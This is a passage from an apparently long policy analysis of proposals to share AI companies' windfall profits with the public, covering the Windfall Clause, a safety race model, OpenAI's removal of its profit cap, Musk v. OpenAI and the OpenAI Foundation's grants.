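The firm gives away $930 billion, about 16% of its profit, and keeps $4.8 trillion before tax. Shared equally among eight billion people, the $930 billion comes to about $116 each for that year.

If the firm earned as much every year for 40 years, an average American would receive about $116 a year, or $4,650 in total. At $10 million for a statistical life, this compensates for a risk of death of about one in 2,000. For a woman who lives on $800 a year, $116 is a 15% raise. Under the logarithmic formula used earlier for survivors' payments, that raise would offset a risk of about 6%, mainly because the formula gives a poor person's life such a low value. At $116 a year, it would take almost 150 years to make the equal payment of about $17,000 a person for a 1% risk.

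Competition would make the payment much smaller. The brackets apply to each firm separately, so five firms that each made profits equal to 1% of gross world product would owe about $10 billion apiece. Everyone in the world would get roughly $6 a year, an eighteenth of what they would get from a single firm with the same total profit. Yet a race among five firms could well be more dangerous than a monopoly.

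O'Keefe and colleagues did not defend these particular numbers, and a company could sign a clause with higher rates or lower thresholds. But they kept the rates modest so that a signatory could still invest and compete. The 1% rate is about what a large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate. A clause that took half of all profit above today's levels would raise much more, but it would be much harder to get anyone to sign.

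### Why directors may promise away profits

Directors manage the company on behalf of its shareholders, who could object if the board promised to give away a fifth of the company's largest profits. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on the law of Delaware, where more large American companies incorporate than in any other state. Delaware allows corporations to make charitable gifts, and its courts generally defer to directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, even when the benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain.

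Gifts must also be reasonable in size. Delaware judges have used the federal tax code as a guide, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. The firm in the table would give away 16%. In the one Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court approved a settlement that included a corporate gift to a museum. The parties disagreed over whether the gift was 7% or more than 15% of the company's net income, and the court called it reasonable without deciding which figure was right.

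O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, so the payment looks absurd in hindsight, but it was probably sensible when the board agreed to it.

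"The Windfall Clause" illustrates how low the expected cost could be with a hypothetical firm that has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If the firm succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the usual return that investors in internet companies demand, and multiplied by the 1% chance, the promise would cost $649 million. Gilead Sciences, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars). In return for its promise, the firm would hope for goodwill from customers, an easier time recruiting researchers who care about ethics, and less risk that governments would seize or heavily tax its profits.

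By the same calculation, the public's claim would be worth $649 million on the day of signing, or about eight cents for each of eight billion people. This measure is too harsh in one respect, because a company that never builds AGI never exposes anyone to its dangers, so the low chance of payment comes with a lower chance of harm. But eight cents is roughly what each person could get for their claim if they could sell it to investors who shared these assumptions.

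The argument also weakens with time. Once a company has a clear prospect of a windfall, the promise becomes expensive, its directors are less likely to make it and its shareholders have a better case against it, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive. Anthropic's market value has passed $1 trillion, but that does not mean it has a clear prospect of a windfall. At a 10% return and without growth, a $1 trillion value requires a profit of $100 billion a year, just below the level at which the first payments would begin. Still, a board that tells the public it may build AGI within a few years would find it harder to call a windfall remote than a board would have in 2020.

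The legal position is less clear for companies outside the United States. O'Keefe and colleagues found a provision in Chinese company law directing firms to "bear social responsibilities", which they considered promising. However, the provision isn't enforceable, and they noted that none of them was an expert on Chinese law.

### What makes the promise binding, and who could sue

American courts don't ordinarily enforce a promise to make a gift, because a contract requires each side to give something. The simplest way to make the clause binding is therefore to have the distributor take on duties in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's part in them.

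If the distributor gave nothing in return, the company's promise could still bind it under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. A court may enforce a promise that the maker should have expected others to rely on, if they did rely on it and breaking it would be unjust. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, drops the need to prove reliance for promises to charity. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate must pay the rest. California and New York still require someone to have acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think that creating the distributor, or persuading other companies to sign, would meet this requirement.

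The distributor could sue a company that refused to pay, but a villager in Azerbaijan could not easily do so because she is not a party to the contract. Under the Windfall Trust she would be a beneficiary and could hold the trustees to their duties, but normally only they could bring a claim against the company. She would have even less power over an ordinary charity, because usually only a state's attorney general may sue its managers for misusing funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor's charter provide for a "contract plaintiff", an outside party with the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

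Shareholders could also challenge the clause, but Delaware courts generally allow only about three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, starting when the directors sign. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986 and argued that each new payment was a new wrong. The court held that any wrong had occurred when the company took on the contract, and that the later payments were simply debts. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who waited for the windfall before objecting would be too late.

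A judge who did hear a late challenge would also have to consider the distributor, which had done nothing wrong. In 2012, a Delaware court thought that shareholders of the energy company El Paso would probably win their argument about its takeover, but it still refused to rewrite the deal on terms the buyer had never agreed to. Delaware law therefore seems to protect a signed clause fairly well, though no court has ruled on one and a contract this unusual could lead to an unexpected ruling.

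### Ways out

A company that owed $930 billion a year would gain by spending any smaller sum to avoid paying. The most obvious way is to let an affiliate that never signed the clause earn the profit. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the clause bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. American companies have often deferred tax by leaving profits abroad, but that would not defer payments under a contract that counts foreign profits from the start.

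A company could not legally pay out the windfall as dividends before the distributor gets its share, because it may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts. Selling the AI system to a company that has not signed the clause would not do much to avoid it either, because the price would count as profit. If the system is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds of any gain, shareholders keep $1 trillion by holding it. If they sell it for less than $3 trillion, they keep less, because the clause takes two-thirds of the sale price too.

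A company can manipulate its profit by spending heavily on data centres or salaries, leaving very little to report. O'Keefe and colleagues considered basing the donation on the company's market value instead, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders, but then a company might have to pay in a year when it made no money.

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks (2023) pointed out that the clause counts profit before tax while the tax code limits deductions for gifts. If governments raised taxes sharply after AGI, tax and donations together could exceed 100% of profit. At today's federal rate of 21%, the firm in the table would lose about 35% of its profit to the two combined. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed an independent body that could let a fair global tax replace the donation.

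Losses or bankruptcy would weaken the promise. A company that loses money owes nothing for that year. If it collapsed after a windfall year but before paying, secured lenders would be paid before the distributor. US bankruptcy law also lets a reorganising company reject contracts that both sides still have to perform, which leaves the other side with a claim for damages. A catastrophe caused by the company's own AI could cause the bankruptcy.

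The two parties can also renegotiate, and no court would object if both agreed. A distributor that depended on the company's goodwill might accept a smaller, certain sum instead of fighting for a larger one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the Windfall Trust might use its money to buy the company or its assets, perhaps with the consent of most living beneficiaries. Such a purchase would return part of the donation to investors. A clause that required an outside body to approve any change would be safer.

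The hardest problem is that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could bribe or threaten officials, or use its own AI to outmatch the distributor's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that gives it an advantage in court. They also suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a strong record of enforcement. These measures all depend on the company obeying a judge, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept no contract can guarantee.

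### Paying in shares

Shares would avoid some of these problems because the distributor would own part of the company and would not have to collect a debt from it. O'Keefe and colleagues considered giving the distributor bonds that turn into shares only if a windfall arrives. They also thought shares could help with the worry that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, because the company could sell new investors shares that ranked ahead of the distributor's. O'Keefe later favoured a version in which the company issues low-ranking equity to the distributor when it signs.

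The promise would be more credible if the distributor held shares from the first day. It would already own its claim, and directors would owe it the duties they owe to other shareholders. If the terms allowed it to sell the shares, it could also raise money before anyone knew how AGI turned out. The amount would probably be small, since buyers would pay little for a low-ranking claim on an unlikely windfall.

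A low rank for the distributor's holding reassures investors less than it seems to. Rank determines who gets paid first when there isn't enough for everyone, as in a bankruptcy. When a company earns trillions, everyone gets paid, and investors care about how much of the total goes to others. Fully exempting new shares from the donation will not put investors off, but it would let a company issue so many that the distributor's holding became trivial.

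### Would a clause make the race safer?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether the clause could lower the risk of disaster as well as share the gains from AI. They started from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which firms race to build transformative AI, meaning a system that would change most of society irreversibly.

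Each firm in the model has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that no disaster happens. After a disaster, every firm gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a firm minds a rival's victory. A firm with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

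When the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. A firm with a small lead cannot afford much caution. If Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The clause makes the winner donate a share *t* of the prize. Firms may dislike the causes that receive the money, and Bova and colleagues call this donation enmity, *w*, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The effect is to multiply the enmity between firms by

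(1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *w*).

Suppose that *w* is 0.25 and the winner gives away two-thirds of the prize. The factor is then 0.4, so enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the leader chooses full safety. The leader previously had a 40% chance of a prize worth 1, and it is now certain of a result it values at 0.83, counting both what it keeps and the good its donation does. The runner-up's expected result rises from 0.2 to 0.67. Everyone gains, because losing matters less and firms no longer need to cut corners to avoid it.

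Some firms would refuse to sign if they could enjoy a safer race while their rivals paid. Bova and colleagues therefore have the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed. They ask when a firm that doesn't yet know its position would gain from joining. In their typical case, with two firms and an *e* of 0.5, firms would pledge the entire prize if donation enmity was at most about 0.4. Without a clause, the chance of disaster in that case is 23%.

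More dangerous races make the clause more attractive, because a firm that expects the race to end in disaster gives up very little by pledging its winnings. With five firms instead of two, the formulas give a 45% chance of disaster, and firms would join at a donation enmity of up to about 0.67, which means they would sign even if they disliked the donation more than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues found that the clause also becomes more attractive when enmity rises and when firms' capabilities are closer together.

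If the model is right, the lower risk would matter much more to the public than the money. A 23-percentage-point drop in someone's chance of dying is worth far more than $116 a year. But in the model, only very large pledges reduce the risk that much. The firm in the table gives away only 16% of its profit. In the example above, a 16% pledge raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to about 0.46, which lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to about 54%.

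Getting every competitor to sign would also be difficult in practice, because any one of them could block the agreement and some may be governments. The model assumes that a firm can make its AI safe if it is willing to spend enough, which is uncertain for AGI.

Bova and colleagues also concluded that firms would rarely want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead. Their formulas only partly support this. A leader whose lead is at least as large as *e* chooses full safety without any clause, so the clause costs it the donation and gives it nothing in return. In the typical case with two firms, this happens in about 56% of races. The firm with the largest lead is also the most likely to earn a windfall, and it has the strongest reason to leave. A court would have to hold it to its promise, but it might be too powerful to sue.

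### A clause for chief executives

Larks's main objection was that the clause could make the race worse. A chief executive ordinarily controls only a small part of the profits personally, and the rest goes to a broad group of shareholders, including people with pensions and index funds. Larks argued that under the clause, management would in practice decide where the donations went, and so would gain influence over perhaps half of all profits.

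A commenter illustrated this with numbers, and Larks accepted the summary. A chief executive who owns 10% of the company normally gets 10% of the profit to spend freely. If the company donates half of its profit, the executive personally gets 5% but may direct another 50% to causes they favour. Someone with strong political views might prefer that. Rivals with opposite views would have more reason to fear losing, since the winner could spend trillions on causes they oppose.

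The race model assumes that every firm values the donations equally, but it can accommodate both arguments. If the winner chooses the causes and values them as much as its own profit, while the losers dislike them as much as they dislike the winner's profit, the clause has no effect on safety. If the losers dislike the causes more than they dislike the winner's profit, safety falls. With the earlier figures, a pledge of half the prize and a loser's enmity of 0.7 toward the donations raise the chance of disaster from 60% to about 67%.

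One commenter pointed out that O'Keefe and colleagues planned for distributors that the company would not control, so the objection does not apply to their designs as written. Larks replied that the post was about how companies would carry out the idea in practice, and that management would have a great deal of say over the terms of any trust. The original proposal offers some support for this, since it mentions giving firms some influence over spending to win their agreement.

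Larks's remedy was to fix the beneficiaries in advance, for example by committing to equal cash payments to everyone alive. The Windfall Trust would do much the same. If the objection is right, naming the recipients at signing would make the race safer. It would also guarantee that the people who bear the risk get the money, but it would not give them any say over the project. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause shares profits and leaves control of advanced AI in private hands.

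### Who has signed

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. Larks, writing in 2023, knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 research, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI address as his contact. OpenAI had already capped its investors' returns, which is a related mechanism, but the cap was part of its corporate structure and not a contract with an independent distributor.

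Even so, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, took up the Windfall Trust as a possible distributor and worked on its legal form, investment rules and payouts. The trust would start with the most economically vulnerable people and aim for a minimum income for everyone on earth. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk by the researcher Anna Yelizarova, described the plan for the trust to receive money paid under a Windfall Clause. For its legal form, she was considering a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, which is a perpetual endowment under Islamic law. In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

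The new organisation has since moved towards advising governments. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. Brown, its chief executive, now concentrates on labour markets, income protection and public finances, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Adrian Brown*. The trust has also compiled a Policy Atlas of social policies, including worker retraining, which the Institute for the Future of Work recommends on its *Windfall Policy Atlas* page. The trust still researches its original idea, and Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* makes the case for a global system of dividends from AI wealth. But such a system would have no money to distribute unless a company signed up, and nothing obliges any company to do so.

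Public money may be easier to obtain, because a tax would not need a company's signature and a government can usually collect what it is owed more reliably than a charity can. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among the ideas it would like to study and perhaps test in pilots, along with higher taxes on capital and public wealth funds. O'Keefe and colleagues supported taxation too, but warned that taxes mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them. The companies most likely to earn a windfall are in rich countries, so a national tax could easily leave the Azerbaijani village with nothing.

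## OpenAI's profit cap and its removal

In March 2019, a year before O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause, OpenAI built a similar promise, a profit cap, into its corporate structure. A profit cap limits what investors may earn from a company and sends the excess to a charity or the public. OpenAI had about 100 employees when it adopted the cap. It removed the cap in October 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion.

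### A return of up to 100 times

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and a way to offer staff something like start-up equity. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money but would be controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees would earn a return up to a fixed limit. Anything above that would belong to the nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

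First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set a lower cap for later investors. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came before their own financial stake. Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts. But OpenAI warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

TechCrunch explained the cap at the time with the example of a $10 million investment, which would have to return $1 billion before the limit took effect. If that investor's share of the profits came to $900 million, the nonprofit would get none of it. If it came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million.

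Later investors, including Microsoft, negotiated their own caps, which Fortune (2019) reported would differ from the first round's. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits", apparently for new investors.

The contracts were private, so outsiders can only estimate how much profit OpenAI had to make before the public received anything. If first-round investors put in $100 million with a cap of 100 times their investment, they could collect up to $10 billion. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. If its cap was seven times, it could collect up to $91 billion. The nonprofit would then have waited until these two groups had received $101 billion, and longer still for employees and other investors to take their share.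 *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, from Sacra, a firm that sells research on private companies, also puts the nonprofit after early investors and employees, with any surplus going to it once the caps were reached.

That was a high threshold, but the promise above it was far more generous than a Windfall Clause. If a company's profit equaled 1% of gross world product, about $1.15 trillion, every year for ten years, it would donate roughly $100 billion in total under the illustrative clause, or $13 for each person alive. Under a cap that let investors keep $600 billion, the nonprofit would get about $10.9 trillion, or $1,360 a person. Even this would compensate an American for only about a one-in-7,300 risk of death, and it is less than a tenth of the equal payment of $17,000 for a 1% risk.

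### The cap begins to grow

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the forum post appeared. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to about 250 times by 2030, 620 times by 2035 and 9,500 times by 2050. By 2050, the investor with $10 million could collect up to $95 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that stake.

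Because the limit rises by 20% a year, an investment that grows more slowly never catches up with it. An ordinary success, growing at the 10% a year that internet investors usually demand, would fall further below the limit every year. A defender of the change could say that the cap was meant for an extraordinary success. If AGI produced almost unlimited wealth, even a limit of 10,000 times the investment would leave most of that wealth to the nonprofit. On that view, the change gave up the public's share of the profits if the company became merely very profitable, but kept it if AGI transformed the economy.

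Whatever its merits, the reported change was possible because the two parties to a contract can rewrite it, and the same possibility threatens any Windfall Clause. The nonprofit's board controlled the company that was negotiating with investors, and the people for whom the nonprofit held its claim had no part in the decision.

### The fight over control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to go further by turning its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. OpenAI had reportedly given investors in its two latest funding rounds the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if it did not end nonprofit control by certain dates.

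Former employees, legal scholars, civil society groups and Elon Musk, a co-founder who by then ran the rival company xAI, opposed the plan. In an open letter in April 2025, a coalition that included Nobel laureates argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of a company that might build AGI.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to its opponents' main demand, that the nonprofit keep control and go on appointing the company's directors. The same announcement ended the profit cap, and everyone would hold ordinary stock instead. Altman wrote to employees that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

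OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control and hold shares worth about $130 billion. According to Fortune, Microsoft received 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion. The Foundation's share was 26%.

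### Two claims on the same company

Under the cap, the nonprofit had a claim on whatever remained after investors and employees had collected everything due to them. Let *V* be all the money the company will ever pay its owners, in today's dollars, and let *C* be the total that capped investors and employees could collect. The nonprofit's share was

*V* − *C* if *V* was larger than *C*, and otherwise nothing.

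The Foundation's shares are worth 0.26 × *V* at any value of *V*. They equal the public's claim under the cap, *V* − *C*, when *V* = *C* / 0.74, or about 1.35 times what the others could collect. The public does better with shares below that value and would have done better with the cap above it. OpenAI never published *C*, so the table uses a low and a high guess.

| Total value of the company | Foundation's 26% | Nonprofit's old claim, if others could collect $200 billion | Nonprofit's old claim, if others could collect $600 billion |
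|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $26 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $300 billion | $0 |
| $810 billion | $211 billion | $610 billion | $210 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $325 billion | $1.05 trillion | $650 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $19.8 trillion | $19.4 trillion |

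On the low guess, the old claim was already better at the company's October 2025 value, while on the high guess it would have become better only above about $810 billion. If the limits did rise by 20% a year, *C* would have grown, and so would the company value at which the old claim became better.

New investment also changes the comparison. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in a round that closed in March 2026. If the new investors had accepted a cap of five times their investment, they would have been entitled to $610 billion ahead of the nonprofit. On the high guess, the crossing point would have risen to about $1.6 trillion. The Foundation loses less from such a round when it holds shares. Unless it received new shares, its stake would have shrunk from 26% to about 22%, but the company would have had $122 billion more to spend.

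The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Starting from a $500 billion valuation, that means a company worth over $5 trillion in about 2040. To match the old claim at $5 trillion, the extra shares would have to make up 62% to 70% of the whole company. OpenAI hasn't said how many there would be.

The new arrangement is clearly better on the timing of payments. The old claim paid nothing until investors had been paid, which might have taken decades, and it would never have paid if AGI had ended in catastrophe. The Foundation can in principle sell shares or borrow against them now. Taylor described the change as giving the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

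### Did the public lose by the change?

OpenAI argues that a cap that drives investors away leaves nothing to share. Venture investors expect to lose their money on most companies and depend on a few enormous successes. Suppose a $10 million investment has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. On average it pays $100 million. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the average falls to $10 million, which only returns the original stake, and no sensible investor would choose it over an uncapped rival. If OpenAI had kept the cap and fallen behind, a company that hadn't promised to share its profits might have built AGI, and the public would have had no claim on them.

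OpenAI raised far more money after it removed the profit cap. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, a total of more than eight times what Microsoft had invested under the cap by 2023. The nonprofit's control of the company did not deter these investors. But AI companies that had never capped profits were also raising huge sums in the same period, and the round does not show how much investors would have paid for a capped return.

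Critics answer that the cap disappeared just as it began to matter. Suppose OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, which is only a guess. A $10 million investment would have bought 1/300 of the company and, without dilution in later rounds, would have reached its $1 billion limit when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The company passed that value in 2025, the year it removed the cap.

They also see a contradiction in Altman's explanation. If competition had made trillion-dollar profits unlikely, the caps would have been harmless and investors would have had little reason to want them removed. A cap deters investors only to the extent that they expect their returns to exceed it, and those are the cases in which the nonprofit's claim was valuable. OpenAI can fairly argue that the cap deterred investors, but then it can't easily argue that the nonprofit gave up little.

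The two sides could settle much of this dispute by estimating the chance of an enormous success and how much the cap would have reduced that chance. Suppose the company will end up worth either $500 billion or $20 trillion, and the others can collect up to $600 billion under the cap. The old claim is then worth more on average than the Foundation's shares if the chance of $20 trillion is above about 1%. At $20 trillion, the old claim pays 3.7 times as much as those shares. Leaving aside the milestone shares, the public therefore gained from the change only if the cap would have cut OpenAI's chance of reaching that value by almost three-quarters.

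A cut that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI grew from about 100 employees to become the leader of its industry while the cap was in place. But it is possible, because training costs have risen steeply. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed a report that the company's spending would exceed its income by that amount this year and by another $40 billion in 2027. At this year's rate, Microsoft's $13 billion would have lasted less than four months.

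This comparison assumes the public cares only about its share of the money. People who bear the risk of AGI might prefer that a developer raise less and move more slowly, and a cap gives investors less reason to push for speed once their returns are near it. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, a pledge this large would also make the race safer, but only if every competitor made it, and OpenAI made it alone.

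### Who could object

The profit cap was a promise to humanity, but hardly anyone had standing to sue over it, meaning the right to bring that claim before a court. When a parent leaves money in trust for two named children, either child can sue a trustee who misuses it. A charity has no such list of named beneficiaries. If each of the eight billion people who might benefit from OpenAI's mission could sue its directors, the directors would spend most of their time answering lawsuits. The law therefore has each state's attorney general supervise charities on behalf of the public.

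OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states, and either could have sued to block the restructuring. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a "statement of no objection". California's Rob Bonta told Fortune that after a year-and-a-half investigation he would not oppose the plan in court. He said he had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose and that safety came first, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

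Under the Delaware terms, a safety committee of the nonprofit can make the company hold back a model, and directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. These terms come closer to meeting the condition of refusal than anything in the Windfall Clause, but OpenAI's own boards still choose the committee's members. The same people sat on both boards in May 2025, when the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board.

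The attorneys general used their power to address control and safety, and let OpenAI remove the profit cap. They had some reason to allow this, because their task is to ensure that a charity gets fair value for what it gives up. The charity gave up a claim on profits above the cap that might never have paid anything, and $130 billion in shares is a defensible price for it. But fair value means what a buyer would pay today, which ignores when the money would arrive. The claim would have paid most if AI had concentrated wealth in a few companies, and the public would need the money most then.

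Voters in Delaware and California elect these officials. Bonta naturally asked OpenAI to stay in his state, where it pays taxes and salaries. But that commitment does nothing for the girl in the Azerbaijani village, who has no vote there and has to hope that what Californians want from OpenAI is also good for her.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors have a better chance than beneficiaries of getting into court, because they can claim that the charity broke the conditions of their gifts. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in February 2024 and said they "stole a charity". According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had not promised to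 remain a nonprofit in return for his gifts, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took under two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk testified that he had trusted Altman's reassurances until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims.

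The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a duty to the charity. The trial did hear from John Coates, a Harvard law professor, and Daniel Hemel, who teaches law at New York University, and neither saw a problem with the for-profit company. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported testimony that the company had created about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. That supports the decision to take investors' money in 2019 more than the decision to lift the cap on their returns in 2025.

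Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal court that hears appeals from California. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk knew was a question of fact. Musk is a poor representative of humanity, since he owns a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. But the case shows how time limits can work against a long-term promise, because this one protected OpenAI from the claim that it had abandoned its original purpose. A similar limit in Delaware would protect a signed Windfall Clause from shareholders who object late. Still, a company that makes a promise about profits decades away has many years in which to change it.

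### What the Foundation has given

OpenAI's nonprofit spent little while the company grew. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when most of the staff moved to the new company. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf warned in the same report that tax forms are a poor measure of the nonprofit's work, because the product was supposed to serve the mission. The nonprofit's giving has grown since the recapitalization, but much more slowly than its pledges.

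| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million paid | Grants, including $1 million to an AI safety fund |
| 2025 | $40.5 million granted | 208 nonprofits, mostly community organisations |
| October 2025 | $25 billion pledged, with no deadline | Curing diseases and "AI resilience" |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion promised over a year | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and communities |
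| May 2026 | $250 million committed | AI's effects on jobs and the economy |
| October 2026 | $50 million granted | 163 nonprofits in 35 US states and Washington, D.C. |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and the $250 million figure comes from La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). The $1 billion includes the first spending towards the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

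The Foundation's stake has meanwhile grown, and was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation* (Dobler, 2026). A billion dollars is 0.6% of that. US tax law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, though the rule is only a point of comparison for such an unusual charity.

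Divided equally among the world's eight billion people, the $130 billion stake came to about $16 each, and $167 billion is about $21 each. At the American value of a statistical life, $16 compensates for about a one in 600,000 risk of death. For the woman who lives on $800 a year, the logarithmic formula implies that $16 compensates for a risk of about one in 4,000. The planned $1 billion in spending comes to 12.5 cents a person.

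But nobody will receive $16. The Foundation decides what to fund, and so far most of the community money has stayed in the United States. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists among the recipients a legal aid office in Bakersfield, California, a group that helps New York renters facing eviction, and a jazz workshop in Nashville that plans to make its concert archive searchable. These may all be good causes, and the grants do not oblige anyone to use OpenAI's products, but who receives them has no connection with who is exposed to the danger from AGI.

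The larger programmes fit the risk better. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* described plans to pay for independent tests of AI models, better detection of biological threats, research on Alzheimer's disease and open health data that researchers anywhere can use. Such safety work protects the villager whether or not she has heard of OpenAI. Cures could be worth more to her than any cash the Foundation could afford, if they reach her. A few projects are already aimed beyond America. The Foundation announced work on forecasts for small farmers in September 2026, and Associated Press' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* reported that OpenAI had committed $50 million alongside the Gates Foundation to train health workers in Rwandan clinics. It is unclear whether OpenAI's share will come from the company or its Foundation.

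Much of this depends on turning shares into cash, and Dobler notes that little of the $167 billion is available as money. A stock market listing would make the shares much easier to sell, and OpenAI has prepared for one. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document US regulators require before a listing, without setting a date. By late October the plan was on hold. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported that Altman had called a listing this year "ill-advised" while concern about AI safety was so high. OpenAI was instead seeking $20 billion from private investors in December, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*.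 At that price, a quarter of the company would be worth about $39 for every person in the world.

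## Anthropic's share pledges

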